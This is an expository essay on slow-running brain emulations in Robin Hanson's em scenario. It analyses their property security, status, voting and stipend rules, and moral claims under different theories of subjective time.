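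Upheavals may also not speed up as much as thought does. Quarrels between politicians would presumably speed up with the politicians, but if revolutions come mainly from economic change, their frequency would depend on how often the economy doubles. At today's growth rate, one upheaval per century is one in every six or seven doublings. At 12 doublings a year, that ratio would produce roughly two upheavals a year instead of ten, which is still far more than any pensioner has to live through now. Hanson notes that the em world would seem more stable than ours to its typical inhabitants, since their economy would double only once in a long subjective lifetime.

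### Why fast workers might leave retirees alone

Hanson is hopeful because people today don't kill retirees and take their property. In the passage Caplan quotes, Hanson says this is because doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political order that everyone else relies on, and because workers have many direct ties to retirees. Ems might hold back for the same reasons if they used the same institutions as humans, or closely connected ones, and kept their social ties. *Introduction* makes the general point that the weak may be safe because the strong need the same institutions to keep peace among themselves.

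The argument fits slow ems better than humans. Hanson admits that ems don't expect to become human. A kilo-em, however, expects to retire in less than two objective months, even if it has just started work. A worker that helped rob milli-ems would set a precedent for being robbed in its own retirement.

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi applies a version of the argument to AI systems. He proposes giving AIs property rights so that they come to rely on the property system. They would then avoid killing humans or stealing from them, because doing so would undermine a system that was extremely valuable to them, and because they might be next. The fear of being next is strongest in a mind that newer models will overtake. Assadi argues that AIs that never become obsolete may still have reason to leave human property alone, but the reason would have to be the system's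 general value.

Suppose slow minds own a fraction *q* of all wealth, and that seizing it would destroy a fraction *d* of all wealth through lost trust, hoarding and legal chaos. Fast owners would hold 1 − *q* before the theft and 1 − *d* after it, so as a group they would gain only if *q* were greater than *d*. If slow minds owned 1 per cent of all wealth and robbing them destroyed 2 per cent, they would be safe from purely selfish fast owners acting as a group.

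Keeping their wealth would make slow minds less safe. A thrifty milli-em that keeps its share remains a target for robbery, whereas a human-speed retiree who spends all its returns soon owns too little to be worth robbing. Ordinary humans would be most at risk at the start, when they owned nearly everything and there was most to gain from robbing them, although the first ems would also be few and have the closest ties to living people.

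The sum also treats fast owners as one group. A small faction could profit from a theft that harmed fast minds overall, since it would keep everything it stole and bear only part of the damage. Slow minds would then depend on other fast minds to stop the faction.

### Objections to relying on shared institutions

Fast minds could organise against slow ones with little interference. Overcoming Bias describes slow retirees as slower to respond to events and to coordinate with others. If kilo-ems spent a subjective year planning a seizure, a milli-em that heard about it on the first day would have about 32 subjective seconds to hire lawyers or move its money. Its fast agents could act in time, but they would be most tempted to be disloyal when their client was about to lose everything.

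Better coordination could also weaken Hanson's argument. Theft from retirees frightens other owners only if they think it might spread. Today, not having retired yet is a poor basis for a political movement, but ems would fall into distinct speed groups with their own districts and cultures. A coalition might therefore credibly limit the theft to one group, for example by cancelling only the claims of minds below a hundredth of human speed. Workers who hoped to retire below that speed would object, but those who expected to end without retiring, including many spurs, would have much less to lose.

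Idle minds also occupy hardware that has other uses. Bostrom and Shulman point out that massacring a human population destroys a country's production, whereas an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can leave the hardware intact and take over what it produces. They add that attackers might exploit weaknesses shared by many systems, so much of the expected damage could come from rare, enormous events. Millions of retirees on the same cheap storage service would be exposed to this kind of attack.

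The hardware that runs slow minds is rather poor loot. The processors of a million milli-ems would run one kilo-em. Their memory is worth much less than those processors if the base speed is seven millionths of human speed, but would pay for 33 more kilo-ems if it is 1/30. The milli-em with one hour's savings has a fund worth about a thousand times as much as the processors it uses. A thief would usually want the fund and could take it without harming the owner, but might erase the owner if that were the easiest way to prevent a lawsuit.

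A slow mind could more easily wait for a court to restore its property. If this took an objective year, a milli-em would be poor for less than nine subjective hours. Hanson expects em law to have some advantages in finding out what happened, since investigators could question archived copies about what somebody knew and intended. But restitution only helps a mind that still exists, so a retiree's most valuable possession might be a paid-up backup in another jurisdiction.

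### Stronger institutions

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections. One tool they suggest is the "treaty bot", an AI built to enforce an agreement permanently. Because its makers could copy the bot exactly, its commitment to a task such as protecting minority rights need not fade as officials came and went. This would deal with the main difficulty for slow minds, that every promise made to them has to outlast the people who made it.

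Both sides would have to trust the bot. They could build it together so that both understood it, but this would fail if one side couldn't detect a flaw the other had hidden. Alternatively, the less sophisticated side could design it and the more sophisticated side could inspect and accept it. The second method suits slow minds better, provided they can produce a capable enough design. An em could do so while it was still working but not after slowing to a milli-em, so future retirees would need to agree on their protections while they were fast, and humans would need to do so before most ems surpassed them.

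Bostrom and Shulman think many uses would need treaty bots with at least human-level general intelligence, which Hanson's scenario assumes nobody can yet build from scratch. Ems might approximate a treaty bot by restarting a trusted guardian from an archived copy before its loyalties could drift, as with the slow mind's delegate. Bostrom and Shulman say exact copying could make tyrannical rule permanent as well as minority rights, and they want several parts of society to supervise any autonomous security force. If the fast minds wrote the rules, a perfectly reliable enforcer could hold slow minds to bad terms for as long as the civilization lasted.

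## Whether slow minds would form a low-status class

Slow minds might get little respect even if their property were completely safe. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that ems would treat speed as a mark of status. He lists things people already admire or look down on, and points out that most would go together with speed in an em economy.

Ems would look down on humans and retirees, among others. Humans would be much worse than ems at most jobs, so their habits and styles would seem low-status too. Hanson thinks ems would be grateful to humans but would not respect them. Retirees would have left work because they could no longer compete with younger ems. Since both groups are slow, slowness would remind working ems of people who had failed at what their society valued most.

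Fast ems would have other traits that people associate with high status. People have long given more status to crowded places and their residents, and slow ems would tend to live away from city centres. Faster ems would more often be bosses, host meetings and win contests that depend on coordination. They would hear news first and so adopt new fashions first. Their brains would be worth more, because running faster takes more hardware, while ems that lost their money would often have to slow down. Slow ems would also seem closer to death, because they would experience so little time before any collapse of their civilization.

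Hanson expects em speeds to clump, with each clump about eight times as fast as the one below. The gaps would give classes clear boundaries, which a smooth range of speeds would not. Every em would belong to a definite group whose members could talk without special arrangements, and joining the group above would cost eight times as much. He concludes that the clumps would create "a class system of distinct status levels". He also expects ems to value order and hierarchy more than people in rich countries do today, so they might take these ranks seriously.

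### Slow ems as ghosts

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares slow retirees to ghosts. He starts from the common idea that life comes in degrees, as when people call the energetic or powerful "more alive" or think of sleep as a partial death. The ghosts in stories were once human, have little effect on the physical world and stay obsessed with old issues. They appear mainly in unusual conditions, such as at night or in mirrors. A slow retiree similarly has less awareness, wealth and influence than a working em, and its mind is set in its ways. It may spend its time watching and judging the workers, who would see it only if they asked for a special view. They could talk to it with some trouble, but it would not be a very useful ally and might occasionally do harm, so Hanson thinks they would usually be wise to ignore it.

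The comparison to ghosts fits slow minds' contact with fast minds better than it fits their own lives. Ghosts avoid company, whereas milli-ems could chat with one another across the whole Earth. Slow retirees can also own shares, and workers who ignore them still owe them dividends. Being hidden from the default view is also weak evidence of contempt, since Hanson expects that view to hide spurs as well, even though spurs do most of the work. The software would presumably hide anyone a busy em had no reason to greet.

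Hanson imagines many layers in this underworld of slow ems. If each common speed is eight times the next one down, a kilo-em is about 14 steps above his middle estimate of the base speed. It is nine steps above if the base speed is seven millionths of human speed, and five if it is 1/30. An em whose career and investments both failed would move down these steps, cutting its spending by seven-eighths each time.

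An em that slowed down would find it hard to return to its former speed. Suppose a kilo-em loses its job, drops one step in speed and spends an objective week looking for another job. It experiences about 2.4 subjective years, while its former colleagues live through 19. At human speed, it would experience only a week. Its skills might be less outdated than one would expect after 19 years, because an economy that doubles monthly grows by only about 17 per cent in a week. A bigger obstacle is that an employer could copy a worker who was already in practice.

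### Slowness, age and poverty

Many of the traits Hanson associates with slow ems depend on which ems happen to be slow. The effects of slowness itself would be easier to see in a young, rich and skilled em that chose to run at milli-em speed because it wanted to see the distant future.

| Reason for low status | Would this em have it? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Poor at most jobs, like humans | It has the skill but would miss every deadline | Lack of skill, or slowness |
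| Inflexible, like retirees | No | Age |
| Little wealth | No, though its brain uses little hardware | Poverty |
| Lives far from the centre | Probably, since it has little reason to pay the rent | Slowness and cost |
| Rarely leads or hosts meetings | Yes | Slowness |
| Late with news and fashions | Yes | Slowness |
| Little life left before a collapse | Yes | Slowness |

This em would escape the stigma of age and poverty but would still be badly out of touch. If a fashion lasted one subjective year among kilo-ems, it would last about 32 subjective seconds for a milli-em, which would miss some 2,700 fashions in a subjective day. An em one step below the kilo-ems would have six or seven weeks for each fashion and could keep up with some effort. It might feel its lower rank more keenly than the milli-em, which would have stopped competing.

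The association with death is weaker than it looks, because a short future need not make a milli-em seem half dead. Hanson thinks ems would not regard the end of a spur as death, even though a spur made for a one-hour task lives only an hour. A new milli-em would live about 17 subjective hours even if the em era ended after two objective years. The association with place also has an exception, since Hanson expects the very fastest ems often to live on the outskirts of cities.

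Speed may also be too easy to buy to be a good status symbol. Hanson expects ems to show off by speaking cleverly rather than quickly, because anyone can pay for faster speech. He also expects nearly all paid ems to earn about the same. A working em's speed would then reveal more about its job than about its talent. But he lists "overly fast ems" among the likely market failures of the em economy. One plausible cause is that ems would buy speed to get ahead of rivals, who would then do the same.

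The larger difficulty is that people don't understand well what earns status even today, as Hanson says in an earlier blog post, *What Status Ems?*. He lists 21 things that might earn status among ems, including wages, wealth, political influence and skill in conversation, but not speed. He points out that which things matter depends on what status measures. If it measures future evolutionary success, the number of copies an em can expect to have would matter. If it measures value as an ally in local politics, influence in local disputes would matter more. A milli-em would probably do badly by either measure, so the conclusion that slow minds would rank low is better supported than the claim that ems would rank one another by speed.

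In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson asks critics to judge his forecasts by whether they follow from simple, widely accepted academic theories. By that standard, his forecast about status is weaker than his forecast about wages, which follows from supply and demand. Bryan Caplan answered that everything depends on which people get copied. He expects employers to choose the most robot-like people, and thinks at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details would then be wrong. Hanson replied that most of the details, such as low wages, city sizes and the use of spurs, hardly depend on personality. Status is not among his examples, and personality would probably matter more there, because a population copied from humble workaholics might care very little about rank.

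### Whether a rank that money can buy is a class

An em with enough money could buy eight times its speed as soon as faster hardware was ready. This would make speed ranks less rigid than many older ones, since nobody can buy a different childhood. Historically, people got status from such things as family, religion, age and occupation. The writer W. David Marx told the Harvard Gazette (2022) that since liberal democratic societies developed in the 18th century, someone can come from nothing, make money and move up.

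However, an em's rank might not change every time its speed does. Hanson compares temporary changes of speed to trips out of town. People from big cities keep most of their status when they visit the countryside, and a kilo-em that slowed down to see a retired friend would likewise still be a kilo-em. By the same reasoning, renting fast hardware for an hour wouldn't raise a milli-em's rank. It would have to stay fast, which requires a lasting income.

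An em could try to hide its low status by running fast and pausing often. One that could afford human speed all year could instead run as a kilo-em, at 1,000 times human speed, for 8 hours and 46 minutes and spend the rest of the year paused. It would seem like an equal in meetings with other kilo-ems, but friends who ran at that speed all year would notice that it was absent for 999 of every 1,000 years they lived through.

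Many ems would also expect to retire to a slow speed one day, which makes this low position more like old age than a social class. It would be a class position for those who enter it early and cannot leave, such as bankrupt ems and spurs retired after an hour's work. Retirees with savings could buy back their speed if returns were as high as Hanson expects, but they would return with old-fashioned manners and few useful contacts. Ordinary humans could not buy speed, and scanning would be their only way out, so for them the ranking would be closest to a caste system.

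### Rank by clan

Hanson suggests that an em's status might depend most on the usual speed of its clan or subclan. This would help a retiree from a successful clan. Six of the 21 possible status marks in *What Status Ems?* belong to the clan, including its wealth, accomplishments and number of active copies. A seventh, the status the clan's original human had before ems existed, would also be the same for every copy. A retired member would share all seven with working members, and might outrank a faster em from an obscure clan.

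Clan status would also solve a puzzle that Hanson raises in the post. By some of his measures, an em's status would change suddenly when a new copy was made, though nobody's opinion of it had changed. A spur that will end in an hour has poor prospects, while the em it was copied from may have a long career ahead. If status came from the clan, both would have the same rank, and an em would keep its rank when it retired.

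But a clan has no obvious usual speed. Suppose one has a working kilo-em and 1,000 retired milli-ems. Most members are milli-ems, the average speed across the whole clan is about human, and the kilo-em does 99.9 per cent of the thinking. The clan would no doubt prefer outsiders to judge it by the kilo-em, which would give it a reason to keep its retirees out of sight. The retirees might seldom be seen anyway, since Hanson expects ems to avoid having two members of one clan at the same social occasion, and a host would probably invite the working kilo-em. Outsiders might also treat the retirees as a separate subclan, which would leave them with little of the clan's prestige.

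Ranking by clan would make status harder for an em to change, because an em can buy speed for itself but cannot easily speed up its whole clan. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, and expects those clans to discriminate against less common ones. A clan that lost its market could become slow and pass its low status to every later copy. This would be much closer to a hereditary class than a ranking of individuals by speed, but the class would consist of unsuccessful clans rather than slow minds in general.

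### Slow minds with high standing

Hanson suggests that slow ems could gain status from a reputation for taking the long view, which would help the few who became trustees. The reputation might be only partly deserved, because a milli-em would have less than a day to think about two objective years of history, while a kilo-em scholar could study the same events for centuries. Still, a trustee who wasn't involved in the workers' current quarrels could seem impartial, and that might matter more to clients than how much it had thought.

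Rich slow minds might gain status in another way, by displaying their wealth. A commenter under *What Status Ems?* cites the economist Thorstein Veblen's work on conspicuous consumption and suggests that ems could gain status by owning or hiring other ems. In societies that admire leisure, a milli-em with a staff of kilo-ems might rank above all of them. The staff would show that the milli-em was rich. Its slowness alone would not impress anyone, because the poorest retirees would be just as slow.

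Most slow minds might not care much what fast workers think of them. In an earlier chapter, *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), Hanson expects ems to base their identity less on individual personality and more on their team. If a whole team retired together, its members could go on respecting one another at their new speed. Hanson makes a similar point about poverty in a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib. He argues that poverty would not bring ems the same pain of low status as it does in a rich society, because most ems are poor.

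### Caplan's objection to "marginalised"

Caplan thinks Hanson misuses the word "marginalised" in applying it to biological humans, since rich owners are in charge even if few of them have jobs. He adds in his Econlib review that robots would no more "dominate" humans than rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders.

In a reply that Caplan reproduces in a later Econlib post, Hanson mainly explains his choice of words. People who heard his talks complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action, even when they understood that humans could for a while own most of the em world and direct how its spare resources were spent. Hanson used similar words to acknowledge their concern. Caplan calls the concern silly and asks whether it makes sense to feel bad for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't personally assemble cars.

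Caplan uses "status" to mean wealth and influence over decisions, which he thinks comes with wealth, whereas Hanson's audiences were worried about work and perhaps about respect. Caplan's example fairly describes rich humans at the start of the em era, if their property rights hold.

Slow ems, like humans, would have little work, but most would own far less. A thousand retirees, each with just enough savings to live at human speed, would together own about as much as one kilo-em needs to retire at its working speed. These retirees would be small shareholders, who rarely control anything.

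Even a majority stake would give a slow em less control than Caplan's example suggests. To a shareholder who thought a millionth as fast as General Motors' managers, the company's history since 1908 would have seemed to last about an hour, and the 2009 bankruptcy would have wiped out the investment within that hour. To one who thought a thousandth as fast, as a human would compared with kilo-ems, the same history would have seemed to last about six weeks. That owner could have replaced the board several times, but with little time to consider each decision.

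Caplan also doubts that wealth would buy regard if ems were psychologically like humans. In a summary of his views on Econlib, he predicts that such ems would develop a radically separate identity and social network within a few of their own generations, and might turn on the humans. Slow ems would start with an advantage over humans, because the workers would remember them as colleagues. But if a career lasts a subjective century, everyone who had worked with a new milli-em would also retire within 53 minutes, as the milli-em experiences time. After that, the ems still at work would know it only from records.

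## Votes, public support and moral claims of slow minds

Votes are the usual protection for people who have neither work nor much wealth, and most slow minds would be in that position. It is hard to say how many votes they should have. The hardware that runs one kilo-em could run about a million milli-ems, so if every mind had one vote, the milli-ems would outvote the kilo-em by a million to one. If votes were proportional to subjective time, the two sides would be equal, because a million milli-ems together experience as much time in a year as one kilo-em, but each milli-em would have almost no say.

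| Voting rule | Votes of the kilo-em | Votes of one milli-em | Votes of a million milli-ems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per mind | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Square root of speed | about 32 | about 0.03 | about 32,000 |
| Proportional to speed | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The compromise in the middle row has the same flaw as the first row. Suppose a mind at speed *s* has *s*ᵃ votes, so that *a* is 0 in the first row, ½ in the second and 1 in the third. An owner whose hardware could run one mind at speed *S* could instead run *N* copies at speed *S*/*N*, which would have *N*¹⁻ᵃ × *S*ᵃ votes between them. More copies therefore mean more votes whenever *a* is below 1, and the incentive to divide disappears only when votes are proportional to speed. Under the square-root rule, dividing a kilo-em's hardware among a million copies multiplies its votes by 1,000.

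### Manufactured votes

Slow copies would need very little computing to add votes. A kilo-em could run an extra milli-em for an objective year with the computing it uses for about nine hours of its own thinking, and 1 per cent of its computing budget would run 10,000 of them. If paused minds kept their votes, its whole budget would store about 143 million voters at a base speed of seven millionths of human speed, but only 30,000 at a base speed of 1/30 of human speed.

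Someone trying to win a single election could use short-lived copies instead of slow ones. Memory aside, the computing that runs a kilo-em for an objective hour could run 60,000 copies that each lived for one subjective minute and cast a ballot. A city could stop this by requiring voters to have lived there for an objective year, but that rule would favour slow copies, which need the least computing to get through a year. If the city required a subjective year instead, each new vote would take a year of human-speed computing. A newly made milli-em would then have to wait a thousand objective years to vote, while a retiree who had lived in the city as a kilo-em would already qualify.

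*Ideas wanted*, a Less Wrong post written for a project at the Future of Humanity Institute, asks whether democracy could survive in Hanson's scenario, and how much of it should. Hanson's book discusses democracy only briefly, and a reviewer thought it strange that this discussion is less than twice as long as the one about swearing. According to an interviewer who disliked the em world, democracy is inefficient in Hanson's scenario and "one person one vote doesn't work". The arithmetic above supports the claim about one person one vote, at least where copying is unrestricted, but it doesn't show that every kind of voting would fail.

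Bostrom and Shulman think that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds. In an earlier paper, they suggest judging whether any restriction is fair by asking whether people would accept it for humans who could copy themselves as easily. They expect that such humans would change their constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". One possible change is to make anyone who creates duplicates share a single vote with them.

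Sharing one vote among copies would treat slow minds quite differently from weighting votes by speed. A kilo-em that slowed down to retire would keep a whole vote if it had made no copies, but if it had made 365,000 spurs and let them all retire, it would have to split that vote with them. Employers would gain nothing politically by making slow copies, and officials would not have to check how fast anyone was running.

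Suppose the rule applied all the way back to the original humans, and every em were a copy of one of 1,000 scanned people. All the ems together would then have 1,000 votes, against about eight billion for ordinary humans. Humans would be slow minds with nearly all the political power in an economy they hardly took part in, and the ems probably wouldn't accept this for long. A government could instead give one vote to every em alive on a certain date and make only later copies share votes, but this would set off a rush to make copies before that date.

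The alternative is to limit copying itself. Shulman and Bostrom mention two ways to limit reproduction in general. Prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, or the state might issue a fixed quota of permits. A quota's effect on slow minds would depend on what it limited. If a city capped the number of minds that could exist at once, a permit would be worth far more to the employer of a kilo-em than to a retired milli-em, so employers would have a strong reason to get the retirees out. A cap on the number of new copies would not put the same pressure on retirees.

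### What votes would be worth to slow minds

People already accept unequal votes in some settings. Plurality, a website about cooperation and democracy, cites companies, where votes go with shares, and international bodies that weight votes by population. Weighting votes by subjective time would be fair if a vote should reflect how much of the voter's life a decision governs. A one-year regulation governs a thousand subjective years of a kilo-em's life and less than nine subjective hours of a milli-em's.

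That argument works badly for decisions about who gets to survive. If a city stops maintaining old storage, the milli-ems stored there could lose their lives, however slowly they think. A city might therefore weight votes by time for ordinary laws, but require a second majority for changes to a short list of basic protections. In that second count, each mind would have one vote, which its copies would share. Kilo-ems could still pass ordinary laws, such as their own traffic rules, without the support of slow retirees.

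Slow minds would find it hard to use even a generous share of votes. If kilo-ems held elections every four subjective years, a milli-em would face one about every two subjective minutes. A campaign that seemed a month long to the kilo-ems would last less than three seconds for the milli-em, so it would have to leave standing instructions or have a fast agent vote for it. Under a rule of one vote per mind, an agent with a million slow clients could decide most elections. The agents would then hold the power, and fast minds would compete to influence them. Slow minds could keep more control by holding a separate vote once every objective year on their agents' instructions. They would still have less than nine subjective hours between votes, while agents running as kilo-ems would act unsupervised for a thousand subjective years.

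Slow minds might find it easier to leave a city than to vote in it. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* says that having no power over Google has never caused him any inconvenience, and asks why government should be different. One answer is that Google's users can usually go elsewhere. Slow minds could move easily too, because a milli-em would hardly notice the time its data took to reach another city, and it could still talk comfortably with its slow friends. Cities that wanted retirees' savings might compete to attract them as residents. But a milli-em would also depend on its agents to notice in time that its old city was turning hostile.

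### Public stipends

A government that wanted to support slow minds with money would have the same difficulty in counting them. Suppose it can pay for one kilo-em's computing for a year, and has to divide this money between a kilo-em and a million milli-ems, none of whom have any other income. Running them all at their usual speeds would cost twice as much.

If the money is split equally among the minds, the milli-ems can run at almost their usual speed, but the kilo-em has to slow to a thousandth of human speed. If each mind is paid in proportion to the subjective time it normally experiences, the kilo-em gets half the money and every mind runs at half its usual speed. The second rule treats each subjective hour equally, but it gives the largest payment to the mind that already experienced the most time.

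Paying according to need seems better, but the government must then decide what a mind needs. If the first need is to stay in existence, the government should pay for storage first. Storing everyone would take less than 1 per cent of the money available if the base speed is seven millionths of human speed, two-thirds of it if the base speed is 1/1,500, and 33 times as much as the government has if it is 1/30. After paying for storage, the government must decide how much thinking each mind needs. It might reasonably pay for a fixed number of subjective hours a year, enough to follow events and see friends, and let minds buy more if they want it.

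People could also exploit each method. Equal payments per mind would reward anyone who made slow copies and kept the money left over after running them. Payments per subjective year would reward running faster, and if they covered the full cost, every recipient could speed up at public expense until the money ran out.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, describes an upload that wants as large a clan as possible. Its copies share the wish and copy themselves too, until the clan can't pay for its electricity and computing. A welfare system might then support them, but if the clan grows faster than the economy, the money eventually runs out, and the uploads must either die or stop copying. The ordinary principle that people may decide how many children to have then conflicts with the principle that society looks after children whose parents don't. Humans reproduce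 too slowly for this conflict to bankrupt anyone quickly, but digital minds could copy themselves much faster, so Bostrom and Shulman think a universal safety net for them would need limits on reproduction in the short run.

Ordinary humans would be most at risk from a badly designed stipend. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds multiplied, an equal basic income would have to fall below what a human needs to live. An unequal stipend designed to do the same amount of good for everyone might be no better for humans, because most of the money would go to minds that were cheaper to support. In their example, the money would buy a year of life for a digital mind instead of a day for a human.

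A milli-em can run for a year on a thousandth of what a human-speed em needs, but it experiences less than nine hours of life in that time. Once storage is included, each of those hours costs more than an hour of a kilo-em's life. On a fixed budget, a government could therefore keep more existing minds running if they were slow, but it would get more total hours of life from fast ones.

Supporting slow ems could cost little if somebody limited the number of copies. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, or all to digital minds that get far more well-being from them, with a compromise that gives humans 0.01 per cent. They think the compromise could be nearly as good as the preferred option from either side's point of view. If kilo-ems gave up the same fraction of their computing budgets, each could support about 100 milli-ems, or about 60 if the base speed were 1/1,500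 and only three if it were 1/30. Shulman and Bostrom note that most people think it acceptable to protect minorities who are expensive to support, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. Each slow mind would cost much less to support than any of these.

A bond would put the cost on whoever made the copy. If savings doubled monthly, a bond that kept a spur running forever as a milli-em would be roughly the cost of an hour's work, plus storage. An employer who had to post it would probably make fewer spurs, or end them when their work was done, which would be a poor outcome if the bond was meant to protect them.

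### Subjective time and moral claims

Stipends and votes are partly matters of convenience, but slow minds might also have moral claims that no government could remove by a vote. Those claims depend on whether ems have experiences. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people should treat virtual animals. In a talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he suggests it may be best to assume that any emulation could have the same mental processes as the brain it copies.

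If a slow em and a fast em are both conscious, it seems clear that both matter morally. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that two beings with the same functions and the same experiences have the same moral status, whatever their hardware is made of. But equal status doesn't settle how to compare an experience that takes a second with one that takes a month. For this they formulate a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, under which "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts" wherever the duration of an experience matters in itself. They say they are not arguing for the principle.

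One of their two examples is a prison sentence. If a court sentences an upload that runs a thousand times faster than a human to four years, that could mean four calendar years, which the prisoner would experience as four thousand, or four subjective years, which would be over in a day and a half. For a milli-em, four calendar years would feel like 35 hours, and four subjective years would take four thousand calendar years, by which time the court would probably no longer exist. To make a milli-em experience a four-year sentence within anyone's career, the state would have to speed it up and pay for the extra computing.

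The principle wouldn't settle every question about the prison sentence, because prisons do more than impose unpleasant experiences. If the purpose is to keep a swindler away from the public, the sentence should be judged by how long it protects the public. Locking up a milli-em for four calendar years provides four years of protection, even if that time feels very short to the milli-em.

Their other example concerns pain. If a fast AI and a human are both suffering, helping the AI may be more urgent, because it suffers for longer in each second of delay. By the same reasoning, a slow mind has an equal claim per subjective year but a weaker claim to urgent help. In one objective hour, a kilo-em in pain suffers for 42 days and a milli-em for 3.6 seconds. Suppose a technician needs ten minutes to cure either one. Treating the milli-em first makes the kilo-em suffer for another week, while treating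 the kilo-em first makes the milli-em suffer for an extra 0.6 seconds.

This rule, applied case by case, could leave slow minds without help indefinitely. There might always be a kilo-em in more urgent pain, so a milli-em might never be treated, even though each delay would add almost nothing to its suffering. A fair health service would probably reserve some time for slow patients. A large group of them would also have a much stronger claim than one. If a fault in a storage centre put a million milli-ems in pain, together they would suffer as much per second as one kilo-em in similar pain.

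A slow mind's claim to urgent help is also weaker only for harms that build up with subjective time. If a fire is about to destroy the hardware, a milli-em needs rescuing within the hour just as much as a kilo-em does, because each stands to lose the rest of its life. The milli-em may have less life left to lose if the era ends soon, but the technician can't delay the rescue on the ground that it isn't suffering much yet.

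Slow minds may have a better claim than possible fast ones in one respect. Some philosophers hold that morality requires people to benefit those who exist, but gives them no reason to create extra people, however happy. Shulman and Bostrom observe that speeding up a mind is especially valuable on such views, because the extra life goes to someone who already exists. A city with spare hardware could start a new kilo-em or speed up an existing milli-em to the same pace. Both would add the same amount of life, but on a strict version of this view, only speeding up the milli-em would count as a benefit. Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject the strict version, because it gives no reason to protect future generations from climate change, but they say a milder preference for existing people may have wider appeal.

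### Mogensen's challenge

Not everyone accepts that subjective time is the right measure. *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2023) argues against the view that a pain is worse if it feels longer, when its intensity and clock duration are the same. The paper considers two accounts of what it means for time to feel long.

A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the few seconds before the car stopped had seemed like five minutes. On the first account, this feeling arises because a person's thoughts speed up, so outside events seem slow by comparison. Mogensen replies that a pain is no worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts move quickly relative to the outside world, though quick thoughts might affect how intense the pain is.

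The second account supposes that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that time feels longer when there are more frames. Mogensen answers that a mind could have continuous experience with no frames to count, and its pain would surely still matter. He allows that more frames might make a pain worse if people were unconscious between frames, but only because the pain would then fill more clock time.

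These arguments mostly do not address the difference between a milli-em and a kilo-em. The two ems differ in the basic speed of their minds, while the basic speed of the student's brain had not changed. Neither em would normally feel that time was dragging or flying. Mogensen makes this point about emulations, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky also distinguish subjective time from the impression of how fast time is passing. A bored kilo-em and an absorbed one live through the same amount of subjective time in an objective hour.

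However, Mogensen also discusses processing speed. He imagines that tiny probes record all the activity in the nervous system of a woman called Simone from birth to death, and that a computer later simulates her life several times. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. Many people find it obvious that each copy's life goes equally well, as far as its experiences are concerned, because each feels the same from the inside. In the forum discussion *Sentience and clock speed* (Tomasik 2011), Pablo Stafforini similarly suggests that running a program faster changes only the "density of experience", and Tomasik agrees that if happiness takes 20 steps of computation, those steps matter equally at any speed. Bostrom and Shulman also say that running a computation in half the time produces the same experience.

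Mogensen objects that "the same from the inside" assumes what it is meant to prove. Comparing two lives requires deciding which moments in them correspond. If one matches moments by clock time, the copies are having very different experiences ten minutes into their runs. Their experiences match only if one lines up the moments by subjective time, which already treats subjective time as the proper measure. Showing that the moments can be matched one-to-one in some way is not enough either. If a mind with almost no memory has a steady pain, every moment of a one-second pain can be matched with a moment of a two-second pain, yet the two-second pain is worse.

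Mogensen also considers the argument that the runs should be treated as equal because they carry out the same computation. The standard mathematical model of a computer, the Turing machine, includes an order of steps but no durations. He replies that this is a known limitation of the model. Conscious experience happens in time, so he thinks a theory that leaves time out is probably incomplete.

This part of the challenge does apply to slow ems. A toothache that feels an hour long lasts 42 days of clock time for a milli-em and 3.6 seconds for a kilo-em. If clock time were the right measure, the milli-em's toothache would be a million times worse. Slow minds would then have much stronger moral claims than fast ones, and the cheapest way to fill the world with happiness would be to put minds in a good mood and run them extremely slowly.

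That conclusion is hard to believe, and it also depends on how the processors are scheduled. Suppose a kilo-em's processors serve a million milli-ems in turn. Each milli-em's hour of toothache then takes only 3.6 seconds of computing, in bursts spread over 42 days. If the milli-em is unconscious between bursts, its pain takes up no more clock time than the kilo-em's. If its experience persists while its state sits in memory, the pain lasts all 42 days. Mogensen mentions both possibilities for human brains. It would be strange if the moral importance of a toothache depended on processor scheduling.

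Unlike Mogensen's memoryless mind, an em also allows moments to be matched without mentioning time, by pairing each stage of simulated brain activity in the fast run with the same stage in the slow run. A pain that lasts twice as long at the same speed has twice as many stages, so it can't be matched in this way with the shorter one. The stages must be of brain activity, not program steps, since dividing the program into finer steps doesn't make anyone suffer more. Mogensen could still reply that this matching leaves out something important about time. But he makes no positive case for clock time, and he takes seriously the idea that some deeper property makes a longer pain worse. Copies with the same computations might share that property.

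If that idea is right, a subjective hour of a milli-em's life matters as much as a subjective hour of a kilo-em's, though subjective duration is not the fundamental reason why. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle would then be a good practical rule for ems who differ only in speed. It seems the most reasonable working assumption, with some allowance for the chance that Mogensen is right to doubt it and slow minds matter more than it implies.

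### Whether slowing a mind down harms it

If a subjective hour is worth the same at any speed, slowing an em down does not necessarily harm it. Suppose an em has enough savings for another 50 subjective years, and a creditor slows it to a thousandth of its usual speed for a week. If it then returns to its old speed and still lives the same 50 years, it has lost no experience. If its virtual world slowed down with it, it might not notice the change.

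Sandberg says in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and always stops experience and identity irreversibly. An em restored from a backup after dying would suffer only a partial death, which seems less bad. Temporary slowing is milder still, because the em keeps the memories it formed since its last backup.

A slowed em does lose its companions, though. A kilo-em slowed to milli-em speed for an objective week lives through ten minutes while its friends live through 19 years. They may have retired or formed new teams, and its children, if it has any, may have grown up without it. Most of this harm would disappear if the whole team slowed down together, so slowing one em would be much worse than slowing its whole circle of friends. The harm would depend as much on which companions stayed fast as on how much the em was slowed.

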